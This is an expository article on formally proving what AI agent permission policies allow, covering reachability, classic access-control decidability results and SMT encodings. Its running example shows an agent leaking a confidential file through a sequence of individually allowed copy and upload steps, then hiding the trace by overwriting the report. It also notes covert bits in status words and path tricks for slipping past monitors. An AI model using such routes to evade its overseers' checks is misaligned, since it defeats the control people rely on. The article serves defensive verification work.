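# Policy proving for AI agents: establishing everything an agent can do under a policy

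## Checking one request and proving what a policy allows

Policy proving uses formal logic to establish everything that a set of permission rules leaves possible. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, among others, now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that carries out the actions the model proposes. *SoK*, a survey of agent authorization (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), describes a loop in which the agent keeps some internal state, takes in inputs and the results of earlier steps, forms an intention, and issues an action that the host system either permits or denies. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a shell command, a file operation or a web request. According to the documentation for OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, agents are most useful when they can read files, install packages, call online services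 and use credentials, but that same access creates the risk.

A policy is a set of machine-readable rules that allow or deny each action an agent proposes. Runtimes enforce these rules in a separate component, because similar rules written into the model's instructions would work only if the model followed them. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page, each sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs) has a supervisor that checks outbound requests against the policy. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can allow a read and block a write to the same service. It also keeps the real credentials away from the agent and substitutes them only after the checks pass. NVIDIA argues that because the supervisor runs outside the agent's process, nothing the model writes can influence it.

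IronCurtain, an early research project by the security engineer Niels Provos, has a similar design. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), every tool call goes to a separate trusted process, which allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The user writes the guiding principles in plain English and a language model translates them into rules, so the person responsible for the policy may not have written any of its rules.

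Both designs rest on old principles of computer security, including two listed in the course notes *Access Control and Authorization*. Complete mediation means the system checks every access every time, and fail-safe defaults mean it denies any access that no rule grants. A system that follows both can still let harm through because it checks each access separately. Shi and colleagues give the example of a command that lists a directory, which looks benign but may be preparation for a command that deletes everything.

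This gap is more pressing for agents than it was for ordinary programs. NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that work for hours on one task, with access to files, tools and the internet, and that start other agents to help them. In NVIDIA's design, an agent that runs into a constraint can propose a policy change for a person to approve or reject, so the policy can change during the work. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that permission review breaks down at the scale of agents. HackerNoon's *Authorization Belongs Inside the OpenClaw Agent Loop (Not at the Edge)* walks through a demonstration in which a denied agent receives the reason, sometimes with a hint about what might be allowed, and plans again. This is good engineering, but it means that the agent can keep pursuing its goal after a request is denied. NVIDIA says in Help Net Security's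 *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) that agents can stray from their task when they meet a blocked action, a bug or a missing tool, and that long tasks add to the risk. NVIDIA sells hardware for the controls it recommends, so its sense of urgency deserves some skepticism, but the HackerNoon demonstration shows the retry loop without any NVIDIA product.

### Three questions about a policy

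To keep the questions apart, this section uses Π for the policy, S for a state of the system and *a* for an action. The state is whatever the analysis tracks, such as which files exist, what they contain and what has left the machine. Π(S, *a*) is either *allow* or *deny*. The transition function δ(S, *a*) gives the state after *a* has run in S. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for a Google DeepMind system that monitors coding agents, and adds the convention that a denied action leaves the state unchanged.

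The single-request check takes one state S and one action *a* and computes Π(S, *a*). A supervisor runs this check routinely. The action is concrete, with every file name and address filled in, and the result holds for that request at that moment.

A single-action proof starts from a property P that an action may have, for instance "uploads a confidential file" or "writes to a system directory". The question is whether any allowed action has it:

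Is there an *a* such that Π(S, *a*) = allow and P(*a*)?

Here *a* ranges over every file path, every host and every method. The possible strings are infinite, so the tools can't test them one by one. Instead, they translate the question into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy the formula or proves that none exist. People are also bad at this task, because rules that look fine separately can combine badly. The guide to *Policy Prover*, a third-party tool for checking sandbox policies, gives examples such as a read-only root directory with a writable directory mounted over it, or a list of permitted connections that a wildcard port range widens.

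The multi-step proof concerns sequences. It needs a starting state S₀ and a description of the states that count as bad. The question is whether any sequence of allowed actions, of any length, leads from S₀ to a bad state. Put in terms of sets, the reachable set Reach(Π, S₀) is the smallest set R for which two things hold:

- S₀ is in R.
- If S is in R and Π(S, *a*) = allow, then δ(S, *a*) is in R.

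The policy is safe, in the model, when Reach(Π, S₀) contains no bad state. Reach(Π, S₀) has to be the smallest set that meets both conditions because the set of all conceivable states also meets them. That larger set would be useless here because it contains every bad state, including those that no allowed action can bring about.

A policy can pass a million single-request checks and satisfy a valid single-action proof, yet still let an agent reach a bad state through a sequence of allowed actions. Even a policy with very few rules can have this problem.

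### A confidential file that leaves in two steps

The following case adapts the running example of Sistla and colleagues. A company gives an agent these permissions and denies everything else:

- It may read and copy anything under /work.
- It may write only to /work/scratch.
- It may upload only files from /work/scratch, and only to api.github.com.

The file /work/servers.csv holds the company's server inventory and is confidential. The agent's job includes reading this file to run local checks and uploading a harmless status report, /work/scratch/report.txt, when it finishes.

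Whoever wrote these rules probably meant to prevent uploads of the inventory, /work/servers.csv, and a single-action proof seems to confirm that the rules do so. Let P(*a*) be "*a* uploads /work/servers.csv". Every allowed upload has a source under /work/scratch, and servers.csv is not there, so no allowed action has property P. The proof is correct and covers every destination and every way of phrasing the request.

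Now let the agent do three things in a row.

| Step | Proposed action | Decision | Where the inventory data is afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload report.txt to api.github.com | allow | servers.csv |
| 2 | Copy servers.csv over report.txt | allow | servers.csv, report.txt |
| 3 | Upload report.txt to api.github.com | allow | servers.csv, report.txt, api.github.com |

Steps 1 and 3 run exactly the same command. The agent never uploads servers.csv, but the inventory still ends up outside the company.

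The reachable set for this case is small enough to compute by hand. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to describe the state: whether report.txt contains inventory data, whether the agent's working memory contains that data, and whether the data has reached the outside host. We write these as three digits, with 1 meaning yes, so the starting state is 000 and any state ending in 1 is bad. We also assume that the agent can copy a harmless file, /work/status.txt, over the report.

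One allowed action leads from 000 to 100 (the agent copies the inventory into the report) or to 010 (it reads the inventory). A second action adds 110, where both the report and the memory hold the data, and 101, where the agent has uploaded the tainted report. The agent can therefore reach a bad state in two steps, without the harmless upload in the table. A third action adds 111 and 001, and a fourth adds 011. All eight states have now been reached, so the calculation ends. Four rounds are enough to cover sequences of any length because the number of states is finite. The agent reaches 001 by uploading the inventory and then overwriting the report with status.txt, after which an inspection of the scratch directory would find nothing wrong.

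Forbidding the agent to copy servers.csv does not solve the problem, because the agent can still read the file, write its contents into the report, and upload the report. The route to a bad state only grows from two actions to three. If Π depends only on the current request, the company has to entirely block access to the inventory, writing to scratch, or uploading, and each of these breaks either the local checks or the status report. To avoid this, the company needs a policy whose decision depends on S, so that it allows the upload in step 1 and denies the identical upload in step 3. Tether does this with labels that follow data from file to file.

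### Permission and authority

The security paper *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) separates a program's permissions from its authority, adapting an earlier distinction by Bishop and Snyder. Permissions are the actions the program may perform on things it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with others.

Their example uses the Unix file /etc/passwd, which Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. But Alice also has permission to talk to Bob, and if she sends him copies of the text, he can in effect read the file without anyone breaking a rule. Bob then has authority to read the file without permission to do so. That authority comes from both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour, so even a complete list of Bob's permissions would not reveal it.

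The agent in the inventory example has no permission to upload servers.csv, but it has the authority to publish its contents. It can write the contents to the scratch directory in one action and upload them from there in a later one, so it doesn't need a go-between like Alice. With several agents, the situation is almost the same as in the original story. One agent can read the inventory but has no network access, another can upload from scratch but can't read the inventory, and each policy looks sensible alone. The single-action proof in the example covers only permission. To establish whether the inventory can leave the company, the analysis has to cover authority, which means following effects through sequences of actions and, where there are several agents, from one agent to another.

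Miller and Shapiro also show that the way a program receives its inputs can affect how much authority it needs. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes the copying program two names. To open the files behind those names, the program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it runs with the user's full access. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell opens the two files and passes the program only the open files, which are all it needs. Miller and Shapiro object that most operating systems run both commands with the user's full access anyway. An agent with a shell is like `cp` because it refers to things by name and uses a common pool of permissions to reach them.

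In general, nobody can predict exactly whether Bob will end up with access, and some sets of rules make the question undecidable. Miller and Shapiro instead offer a conservative bound on authority, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The simplest bound uses only the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program will do anything it can. A tighter bound also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave. Miller and Shapiro blame a series of mistaken impossibility results on stopping at the simple bound. Theorists had "proved" that a type of system could not enforce policies that programmers were already enforcing with it, using small trusted programs.

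The inventory case has room for such a program. Suppose the agent could upload only through a small tool that accepts a job number and one of five status words, and composes the report itself. Permissions alone would still give "maybe", because something that the agent controls can send data out. Knowledge of how the tool behaves would allow a "no", at least for the contents of the file. (An agent determined to leak could still encode a few bits in its choice of status word.)

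The hostile assumption is the right one for the language model itself. Sistla and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, able to propose any terminal command and fully informed about the policy, but unable to alter the monitor. Shi and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever issue a forbidden action. Under the hostile assumption, a policy proof avoids this problem because it covers everything the policy would let *any* agent do, so it doesn't have to predict what a particular agent will do.

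### Over-approximation, soundness and witnesses

Assuming the worst about the agent is one case of over-approximation, which means using a model that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly some that the system lacks. In Tether, for example, if a script reads a.txt and later writes b.txt, the monitor treats data as having passed from a.txt to b.txt, even if the script wrote something unrelated. It does this because system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, do not show which bytes came from where.

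A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports a proof. Suppose a method checks a set R′ that contains the starting state and is closed under allowed actions. The reachable set is the smallest such set, so R′ contains it. If R′ has no bad states, neither does the reachable set, so the method is sound even though it doesn't compute the reachable set exactly.

Overestimating what an agent may have seen causes false alarms. When an agent runs a text search across the whole disk, the search program opens secret files along with the rest, so Tether assumes that the agent has seen the secrets and blocks later actions, even though the secrets may never have appeared in the output. A cruder model causes more false alarms. In the inventory case, one could assume that any file in scratch might hold anything the agent can read. That assumption is sound, but it blocks every upload,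 including the honest status report in step 1. Most of the skill lies in building a model that misses nothing but raises few enough false alarms that people do not learn to ignore it.

Systems like IronCurtain can allow an action, deny it, or ask a person to decide. Asking is a precaution at run time, but a sound proof should count the action as allowed, because the person may approve it. Otherwise the result depends on every future reviewer being careful.

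All of this holds within a model of the machine, so a logically valid proof can still be false about the machine itself if the model leaves something out. Early versions of Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name, so data could move without the monitor detecting it. File paths can also be misread. As plain text, /work/scratch/../servers.csv begins with /work/scratch and could be mistaken for a scratch file, but the operating system resolves it to the inventory. Tether therefore reduces each path to a standard form.

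When the property fails, a good tool returns a witness, which is a concrete action or sequence of actions that breaks the property. For a single-action proof, the witness is one request with all the details filled in. NVIDIA says its policy prover either establishes that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it. In the inventory case, the witness to a multi-step failure is the pair "copy servers.csv to report.txt, upload report.txt". Reviewers can see the problem in this pair even if they would struggle to find it in the three rules.

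Witnesses are also easy to verify by running the single-request check on each action in turn, applying δ, and looking at the final state. How the tool found the sequence doesn't matter. Sistla and colleagues rely on this when they let a language model propose proofs and counterexamples. Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, then checks them. If the model of the system over-approximates, a witness may work only in the model, but replaying it in a sandbox usually shows whether it works on the real system.

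Tether may also exhaust its search budget before it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which leaves the policy's safety unknown. Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that the policy is safe. In the inventory case, a search through every allowed sequence of one action finds no leak, but a search through sequences of two actions finds a leak.

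## What theory shows can and cannot be decided

Under some kinds of rules, a search for a leak can run out of time no matter how fast the computer is. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can decide, for every permission system, whether someone could eventually obtain a given right. Such a problem is called undecidable, which means that any program that attempts it must answer wrongly or run forever on some inputs. The proof depends on what the rules can do. Modest restrictions on the rules make the question decidable but slow to answer, and stronger ones make it fast to answer.

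### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues describe a system as a table. Each row stands for a subject, an active party such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so one subject can hold rights over another. Each cell lists the rights one subject has over one object. A finite set of commands changes the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it performs a fixed series of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. Commands have no loops or branches and cannot test for the absence of a right.

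In one of their examples, a user called Sam runs a command to create a file called Data. The command adds a column for the file and enters the right *own* in Sam's cell. A second command lets a file's owner give other users rights to it, and Sam uses it to give Joe the right to read Data. Joe cannot pass this right on because the second command checks that the user running it has *own*, which Joe lacks.

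The safety question is whether, starting from a given table, some sequence of commands can lead to a point where a command enters a right *r* in a cell that did not contain it before. If so, *r* leaks. This is a multi-step question in which the table is the state. The actions here change the permissions themselves, whereas in the inventory case the permissions stayed fixed and data moved.

A leak in this sense isn't always bad, since most systems exist to let people share things. Sam can always hand out the right to read Data, so a test that includes him will trivially show a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting from the table anyone the owner trusts not to give the right away. The test then covers what the remaining parties could do together.

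Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not hold it just before. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give the example of a subject that holds a right, loses it through one command and regains it through another. This counts as a leak, even though nobody has gained anything since the start. Tripunitara and Li prefer to count a right only if it appears where the starting table did not have it and is still there when the command ends. Whether a right can leak remains undecidable under their definition. The older definition has an advantage for confidential data because it also counts a right that a command enters and immediately deletes, and a program that can read a file even for a moment can copy it.

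### A permission table that computes

The proof of undecidability shows that a permission table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine uses that symbol and its current state to determine which symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. A Turing machine can carry out any computation, and no program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

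Harrison and colleagues encode the machine as follows:

- Each tape cell is a subject, and its symbol is a right that the subject holds over itself.
- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The subject under the head also holds, over itself, a right named after the machine's current state.
- The last subject holds a right called *end*.

Suppose the machine, in state *q* and reading X, should write Y, move left and enter state *p*. The matching command takes two subjects and checks that the first owns the second and that the second has *q* and X over itself. It then deletes *q* and X, enters Y in their place, and gives the first subject *p*. Right moves work the same way, except that at the end of the tape the command also creates a new subject and moves the *end* mark to it.

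At most one command applies at any time, so the table has to follow the machine step by step. The right named after the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether a given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no such program exists.

The problem can be undecidable even for an analyser written for one specific system. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, and a single fixed set of commands can imitate such a machine. No algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table under those commands.

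Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to deciding whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No program can do this for every grammar, but compiler writers use a test that recognises a large class of unambiguous grammars, and most programming languages have a grammar in that class. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues wanted an equally useful class of permission systems, but thought it would be very hard to find.

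### Which features make the question hard

Some restrictions make the question decidable but still slow to answer, and the resulting problems are often NP-complete or PSPACE-complete. When a problem is NP-complete, a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but every known method of finding that proof may take time exponential in the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder. A computer can solve them with a reasonable amount of memory, but the sequence of steps to the answer may be exponentially long.

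The table below combines the cases in Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* with those in Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

| Restriction on the rules | Safety question | Feature responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | The table can imitate any computer |
| One basic operation per command | Decidable; NP-complete if the commands vary | One new subject can stand in for all the others |
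| No creation of subjects or objects | Decidable; PSPACE-complete | The number of possible tables is finite but enormous |
| No deletion or destruction, two conditions per command | Undecidable | The table can still grow without limit |
| No deletion or destruction, one condition per command | Decidable | No command can check that two facts hold together |

If each command performs only one operation, no command can both create something and give someone rights over it. New subjects are therefore indistinguishable when they are created, and an analysis can merge them into one. Harrison and colleagues use this to limit how long the shortest route to a leak can be. Their proof also left out every deletion. Tripunitara and Li showed that this was a mistake, because losing and regaining a right counts as a leak. The corrected limit is somewhat higher but still polynomial, so the complexity result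 still holds.

The restriction is too severe for ordinary systems, since even creating a Unix file and recording its owner takes two operations. But the idea of merging also applies to agents. A rule that covers everything under /work/scratch treats all new files there alike, so an analysis can represent them by one imaginary file that holds whatever any of them might hold. This over-approximates the real system and keeps the model finite however many files the agent creates.

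Limiting the number of objects, as in the case without creation, makes the question decidable but not easy, because a table with only a few hundred yes-or-no entries already has more possible contents than any computer could list. The question therefore stays hard even on real computers, whose finiteness is a common objection to undecidability results.

For systems with one operation per command, every unsafe table has a short proof that it is unsafe. But Harrison and colleagues think that probably no proof method can guarantee a short proof of safety for every safe table.

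### Take-grant and the inventory graph

Take-grant, a model from the same period, gives up most of this freedom. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that its safety question needs only time proportional to the size of the system. As Bishop describes it, the model is a graph in which arrows carry rights from subjects to other subjects or to objects. Nobody can write new commands. There are only four rules for changing rights:

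- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* may acquire any right that *y* has over something else.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* may give *y* any right that *x* has over something else.
- **Create:** a subject may create a new node and receive any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject may give up its own rights.

Rights can travel against the direction of the arrows if both parties cooperate. Suppose *x* has the take right over *y*, and *x* can read a file that *y* cannot. First *y* creates a new node, keeping the take and grant rights over it. Then *x* takes the grant right over that node from *y* and uses it to give the node the right to read the file. Finally *y* takes the read right from the node.

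So subjects joined by take or grant arrows, in either direction, can share every right that any of them has. Bishop calls such a group an island. To check whether someone can obtain a right, a program looks for a chain of islands from a holder of the right to that person, linked by a few permitted patterns of arrows. The search needs only the original graph because, however many nodes subjects create, new nodes only help move rights along paths already in that graph. Removing a right never opens a path, because no rule requires a right to be absent.

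Bishop adds four rules for how information can move without transferring any rights. One of them, *pass*, lets information flow from one thing to another when a subject can read the first and write to the second. A program can test in linear time whether any combination of these rules and the earlier ones lets information get from one place to another.

The servers.csv case is easy for the same reason. A checker can build a graph with a node for each place where data can be (servers.csv, status.txt, the agent's memory, report.txt and api.github.com) and an arrow wherever an allowed action can move data from one place to another. Reading gives arrows from the files to the memory. Copying gives arrows from servers.csv and status.txt to report.txt, writing gives one from the memory to report.txt, and uploading gives one from report.txt to api.github.com. The checker then marks servers.csv and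 repeatedly marks every node that an arrow reaches from a marked one.

1. The first round marks the memory and report.txt.
2. The second round marks api.github.com, so the inventory can leave the company.
3. The third round marks nothing new, and the calculation ends.

The set of marked nodes is the closure of the graph from servers.csv. The program needs to look at each arrow only once, so the work is at most proportional to the size of the graph. With 40 places there are at most 1,560 arrows between different places, while a list of every combination of "holds the data" and "does not" would have over a trillion entries.

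This method never removes a mark, although the real agent can clean report.txt by overwriting it. This omission is harmless here because no company rule requires a file to be clean, so cleaning one never makes a new action possible.

If the policy allows the upload only while report.txt holds no inventory data, a program that ignores this condition will keep the last arrow and report a leak that cannot happen. A better model omits the arrow, because the policy denies the upload exactly when it would carry the inventory. Other conditions of this kind are harder to remove, particularly when an agent has to give up one thing before it can get another.

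### When roles and trust change

That situation is common in companies that give permissions to roles, such as cashier, and let administrators change who holds each role. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, examines how hard it is to determine whether a given user can ever get a given role. The general problem is PSPACE-complete.

One of their examples is a bank where nobody may be a loan officer and a cashier at once. Three different administrators control the cashier, loan officer and ordinary employee roles. Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer only if the cashier administrator removes him from that role, the employee administrator makes him an employee, and the loan officer administrator then makes him a loan officer. Because he has to lose one role to gain another, an analysis that only adds up what he could obtain does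 not describe his position correctly.

Jha and colleagues varied the rules to find where the difficulty comes from:

- If administrators can remove roles, and some rules require a user *not* to hold a role, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Bans on holding two roles together have the same effect. The shortest route to a role may be exponentially long.
- If administrators can never remove roles, the problem becomes NP-complete. A route can then have no more steps than there are roles, but choosing the right steps may still be hard.
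- If there are no bans and no conditions that require a role to be absent, a program can solve the problem in linear time, whether or not administrators can remove roles. It keeps applying rules of the form "anyone with roles A and B may have role C" until nothing changes.
- If assigning a role has no preconditions at all, quadratic time is enough, even with bans. Jha and colleagues place the role system of the Oracle database here.

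So removal causes difficulty only when it can make something else possible. Jha and colleagues note that analysts of network attacks often avoid this difficulty by assuming that an attacker who gains a privilege never loses it.

The conference paper *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* reached the PSPACE result partly through a connection with planning in artificial intelligence. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions, each with preconditions and effects, that leads from a starting state to a goal. An agent looking for a way around its restrictions does much the same. A proof that it cannot succeed has to rule out every such sequence, because the agent needs only one.

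Most of this work assumes that the roles that give administrators their power are separate from the ordinary roles that administrators assign. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, by Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, calls this separate administration. Under this assumption, an analysis can follow one user and ignore everyone else's changes. Without it, the straightforward method has to track all users together, and the number of states grows very quickly. A company that let agents approve each other's permission changes would lose this simplification.

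Ninghui Li, John Mitchell and William Winsborough studied a broader question about trust policies, in which one organisation relies on others to decide who qualifies for something. For example, a shop might give a discount to anyone a university certifies as a student, without controlling the university's list. Their approach, security analysis, divides the parties into trusted and untrusted. Jha and colleagues define it as determining whether the untrusted parties can bring about a state with some unwanted feature while the trusted ones take no action. At the bank, if the administrators for employees and loan officers are trusted, Bob the loan officer can never become a cashier, because only a trusted administrator could remove him from his current role.

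When membership depends only on positive statements such as "the university certifies Ann", checking one extreme case answers the simplest questions. An outsider can get the discount only if they would get it when the untrusted parties add every statement they can and withdraw none. Ann can lose it only if she would lose it when they withdraw everything they can and add nothing. Comparing two groups is harder. "Everyone with access is an employee" can fail if the first group grows while the second does not, and neither extreme case necessarily reveals this. Jha and colleagues discuss earlier work on roles in which the rules for change were very simple, but comparisons of this kind still made the analysis NP-hard. The property a company wants to prove can therefore cause as much difficulty as the policy.

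### Predicting an agent and bounding a policy

These results cover everything the untrusted parties could do, without predicting what anyone will do. The impossibility result of Shi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, instead concerns the agent itself. The exact result is that no procedure can decide, for arbitrary agents, whether some input would lead the agent to *generate* a sequence of actions that violates a fixed permission set.

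Suppose a verifier could decide, for every agent, whether it will ever delete the root directory. For any Turing machine M and input *w*, we can build an agent that ignores everything from outside, simulates M on *w*, and deletes the root directory if and only if M halts. The verifier would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when M halts, so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

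The argument is valid for idealised agents with unlimited memory that follow their instructions exactly. A real agent with fixed memory has finitely many configurations, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, although there are far too many to search. The theorem also does not rule out a proof about one particular agent. For example, an agent that does nothing is always safe, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

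The theorem's larger limit is that it covers only what the agent tries to do. If a policy denies every deletion of the root directory, the same agent cannot delete it, even though nobody knows whether M halts and therefore whether the agent will attempt the deletion. Proving this requires showing only that no allowed action deletes the directory, which does not depend on M.

Shi and colleagues conclude that static permissions cannot govern agents, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. They also argue against permission systems that use the current context, because checking only the next step misses harmful sequences and predicting the whole sequence would require simulating the agent. A multi-step proof avoids both problems because it covers every sequence the policy allows.

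*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the states a model would reach through its own behaviour from those it can reach when an external checker rejects every action that would break a security rule. Its guarantee covers only the second set. The paper wrongly argues that the first set must include bad states when the model is attacked, because the model's behaviour is undecidable. Undecidability means only that no general method can determine, for every model, whether it can reach a bad state. Some models in the class may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove that they are.

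In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a theorem that assumes a hostile AI. They represent the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted type at every step. The agent framework is the ordinary software around the AI that turns its output into effects. If the framework's policy holds for every action the empty procedure could return, it holds for every real model, whatever its training or intentions. They checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework. The guarantee assumes that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface, so it does not cover effects produced by a bug in Python or the operating system.

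Leaving out the agent's behaviour removes only one source of undecidability. Harrison and colleagues also left out behaviour, but their question was still undecidable because the rules were too powerful. Although the theorem about agents does not apply to policy proving, the policy language and the model of the system must still be restricted enough to analyse.

It also has a drawback, because the proof covers sequences that the actual agent would never try. An honest agent might run its checks on servers.csv for years without copying the file into its report, but the proof that the inventory stays inside the company would still fail because the policy allows the copying. The company then has to tighten the policy, which may prevent some useful work, or knowingly accept the risk.

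One way to get fewer alarms is to trust some of the parties, as Bishop does in an example set in an office. Alice may read confidential documents. Cathy sits behind her and can read over her shoulder, but only when Alice reads at her desk. Bobby, the head of security, has a master key to the desks, so he can copy Alice's key to the vault and read the documents without her help. A test for the case where everyone cooperates shows that both Cathy and Bobby can get the information. Bishop defines a second test, also linear in time, for the case where people with access refuse to pass the information on. It shows that only Bobby can get it, but this result is correct only if Alice never reads the documents at her desk. An operator could trust a language model in the same way, but the result would then depend on a prediction about the model's behaviour, which the proof was meant to avoid.

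### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

Other aims are out of reach because a monitor that watches an agent at work cannot enforce them. The computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that observe the actions of one run as they happen and can stop the run before the next action. Such a monitor has no information about the future or about other possible runs. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties. "Safety" here has a broader meaning than in the access matrix. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "Never upload servers.csv" and "never enter a bad state" are both safety properties.

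Non-interference requires that what outsiders see does not depend on the secret. Checking this means comparing runs, so non-interference is not a property of this kind. Suppose an agent has read the inventory, can send out only one of five status words, and sends "delayed". The word reveals nothing about the file if the agent would have sent it whatever the inventory contained, but it does carry information if a different inventory would have led the agent to send "done". The monitor sees the same actions in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

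A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule about single runs, for example that nothing the agent writes may leave once it has read the inventory. This rule blocks a "delayed" that reveals information, but it also blocks an innocent one. Proofs that rely on the hostile assumption are over-cautious in the same way.

Guarantees of eventual completion fall outside Schneider's class because they depend on what the agent does later. Suppose the agent must eventually upload its status report. However long it has gone without doing so, it might upload the report in its next action, so the requirement never definitely fails while the agent is running. Stopping the run would only make failure certain. A deadline of 100 actions would set a point at which the requirement definitely fails if the report has not been uploaded. The monitor could then refuse everything except the upload as the hundredth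 action, but it could not make the agent propose the upload.

A policy proof cannot show that the agent will complete its task either, since it covers an agent that does anything, including nothing. It can show that completion stays possible, meaning that from every reachable state some allowed sequence of actions ends with the report uploaded. This holds under the company's original rules, because the agent can always copy status.txt over the report and upload it. It fails under the stricter rule, because the agent's job includes reading the inventory for its local checks, and after that it can never send the report.

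## Solver proofs about single actions

A single-action proof needs no transition function, because it concerns only one request and the decision on it, not what happens afterwards. It therefore avoids the difficulties caused by growing tables and by roles that people gain and lose. The number of possible requests is still infinite, but SMT solvers handle them all with a single formula.

### SAT and SMT

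SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a formula true. The formula joins the variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), for example:

(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ ¬C

The last part forces C to be false. The middle part then forces A to be false, so the first part forces B to be true. These values satisfy the formula. If we add "∧ ¬B", no values work, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A SAT solver does much the same on a larger scale. It picks a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It records the combination that failed so that it never tries it again. SAT is NP-complete, so some formulas take very long, but solvers handle many large practical ones well.

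To prove that a statement always holds, one gives the solver the statement's negation. An "unsatisfiable" result means that nothing satisfies the negation, which proves the statement.

SAT has only yes-or-no variables, but policies also contain text and numbers. A program can encode text as yes-or-no variables only up to a fixed length. Hughes and Bultan used a SAT solver to compare access policies within such a limit. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues object in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that the limit makes the method unsound, since a violation may involve longer text.

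SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver adds methods for reasoning about particular kinds of data, such as whole numbers, strings or patterns of bits. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) has a small example in which an engineer assumes that every request uses a port above 1024 or a port no higher than 80. The opposite is:

¬(port > 1024) ∧ ¬(port ≤ 80)

The solver first treats the two comparisons as true-or-false variables and finds that both must be false. Its arithmetic component then looks for a whole number greater than 80 and at most 1024, and returns 81. Port 81 is the witness that the engineer was wrong. If the formula had required a port above 1024 and no higher than 80, the arithmetic component would have rejected that combination and, with no others left to try, the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable".

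Solvers can also return "unknown" when they run out of time or have no complete method for the formula. A policy checker has to treat the property as unproven in that case.

### How a policy becomes a formula

Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, a tool that turns the access policies of Amazon Web Services (AWS) into formulas. Every request has a principal *p* (whoever makes it), an action *a*, a resource *r* and a context, which holds details such as the network address the request came from. These become the variables. One of their examples protects the files of a university course with two rules:

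- Allow anyone to read any file under cs240/.
- Deny students the file cs240/Answer.pdf.

The allow rule becomes A₁, and the deny rule becomes D₁:

A₁: *a* = read ∧ *r* matches cs240/\*

D₁: *a* = read ∧ *p* = students ∧ *r* = cs240/Answer.pdf

The policy grants a request when A₁ ∧ ¬D₁ is true. Where a rule lists several people or files, "or" joins the alternatives, while "and" joins the different fields. With more rules, the formula for the whole policy is:

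(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

A request that matches no allow rule makes the left half of the formula false, so the policy denies by default. A request that matches any deny rule makes the right half false, so one denial overrides any number of permissions. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

The formula also shows a mistake in the example. The deny rule mentions only students, so a stranger can read the answers. A solver finds this by setting *p* to any other value.

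Context needs more care because a request may omit some of it. In another case from Backes and colleagues, a message queue should accept messages only from a source called mytopic. The ordinary version of the rule requires the request to name a source and the source to be mytopic. With AWS's ForAllValues prefix on the operator, the rule requires the source to be mytopic only if the request names one. A request that names no source passes, so anybody can send messages to the queue. Zelkova catches this because it gives each optional field a second variable for whether the field is present, and the solver can set that variable to absent. Someone who searched the policy text for dangerous wildcards would probably miss the problem, since both versions appear to restrict the source.

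The encoding represents each network address as a string of bits. The range 11.22.33.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits of an address, and 11.22.0.0/16 fixes the first 16 to the same values. A solver can therefore prove that every address in the first range is also in the second.

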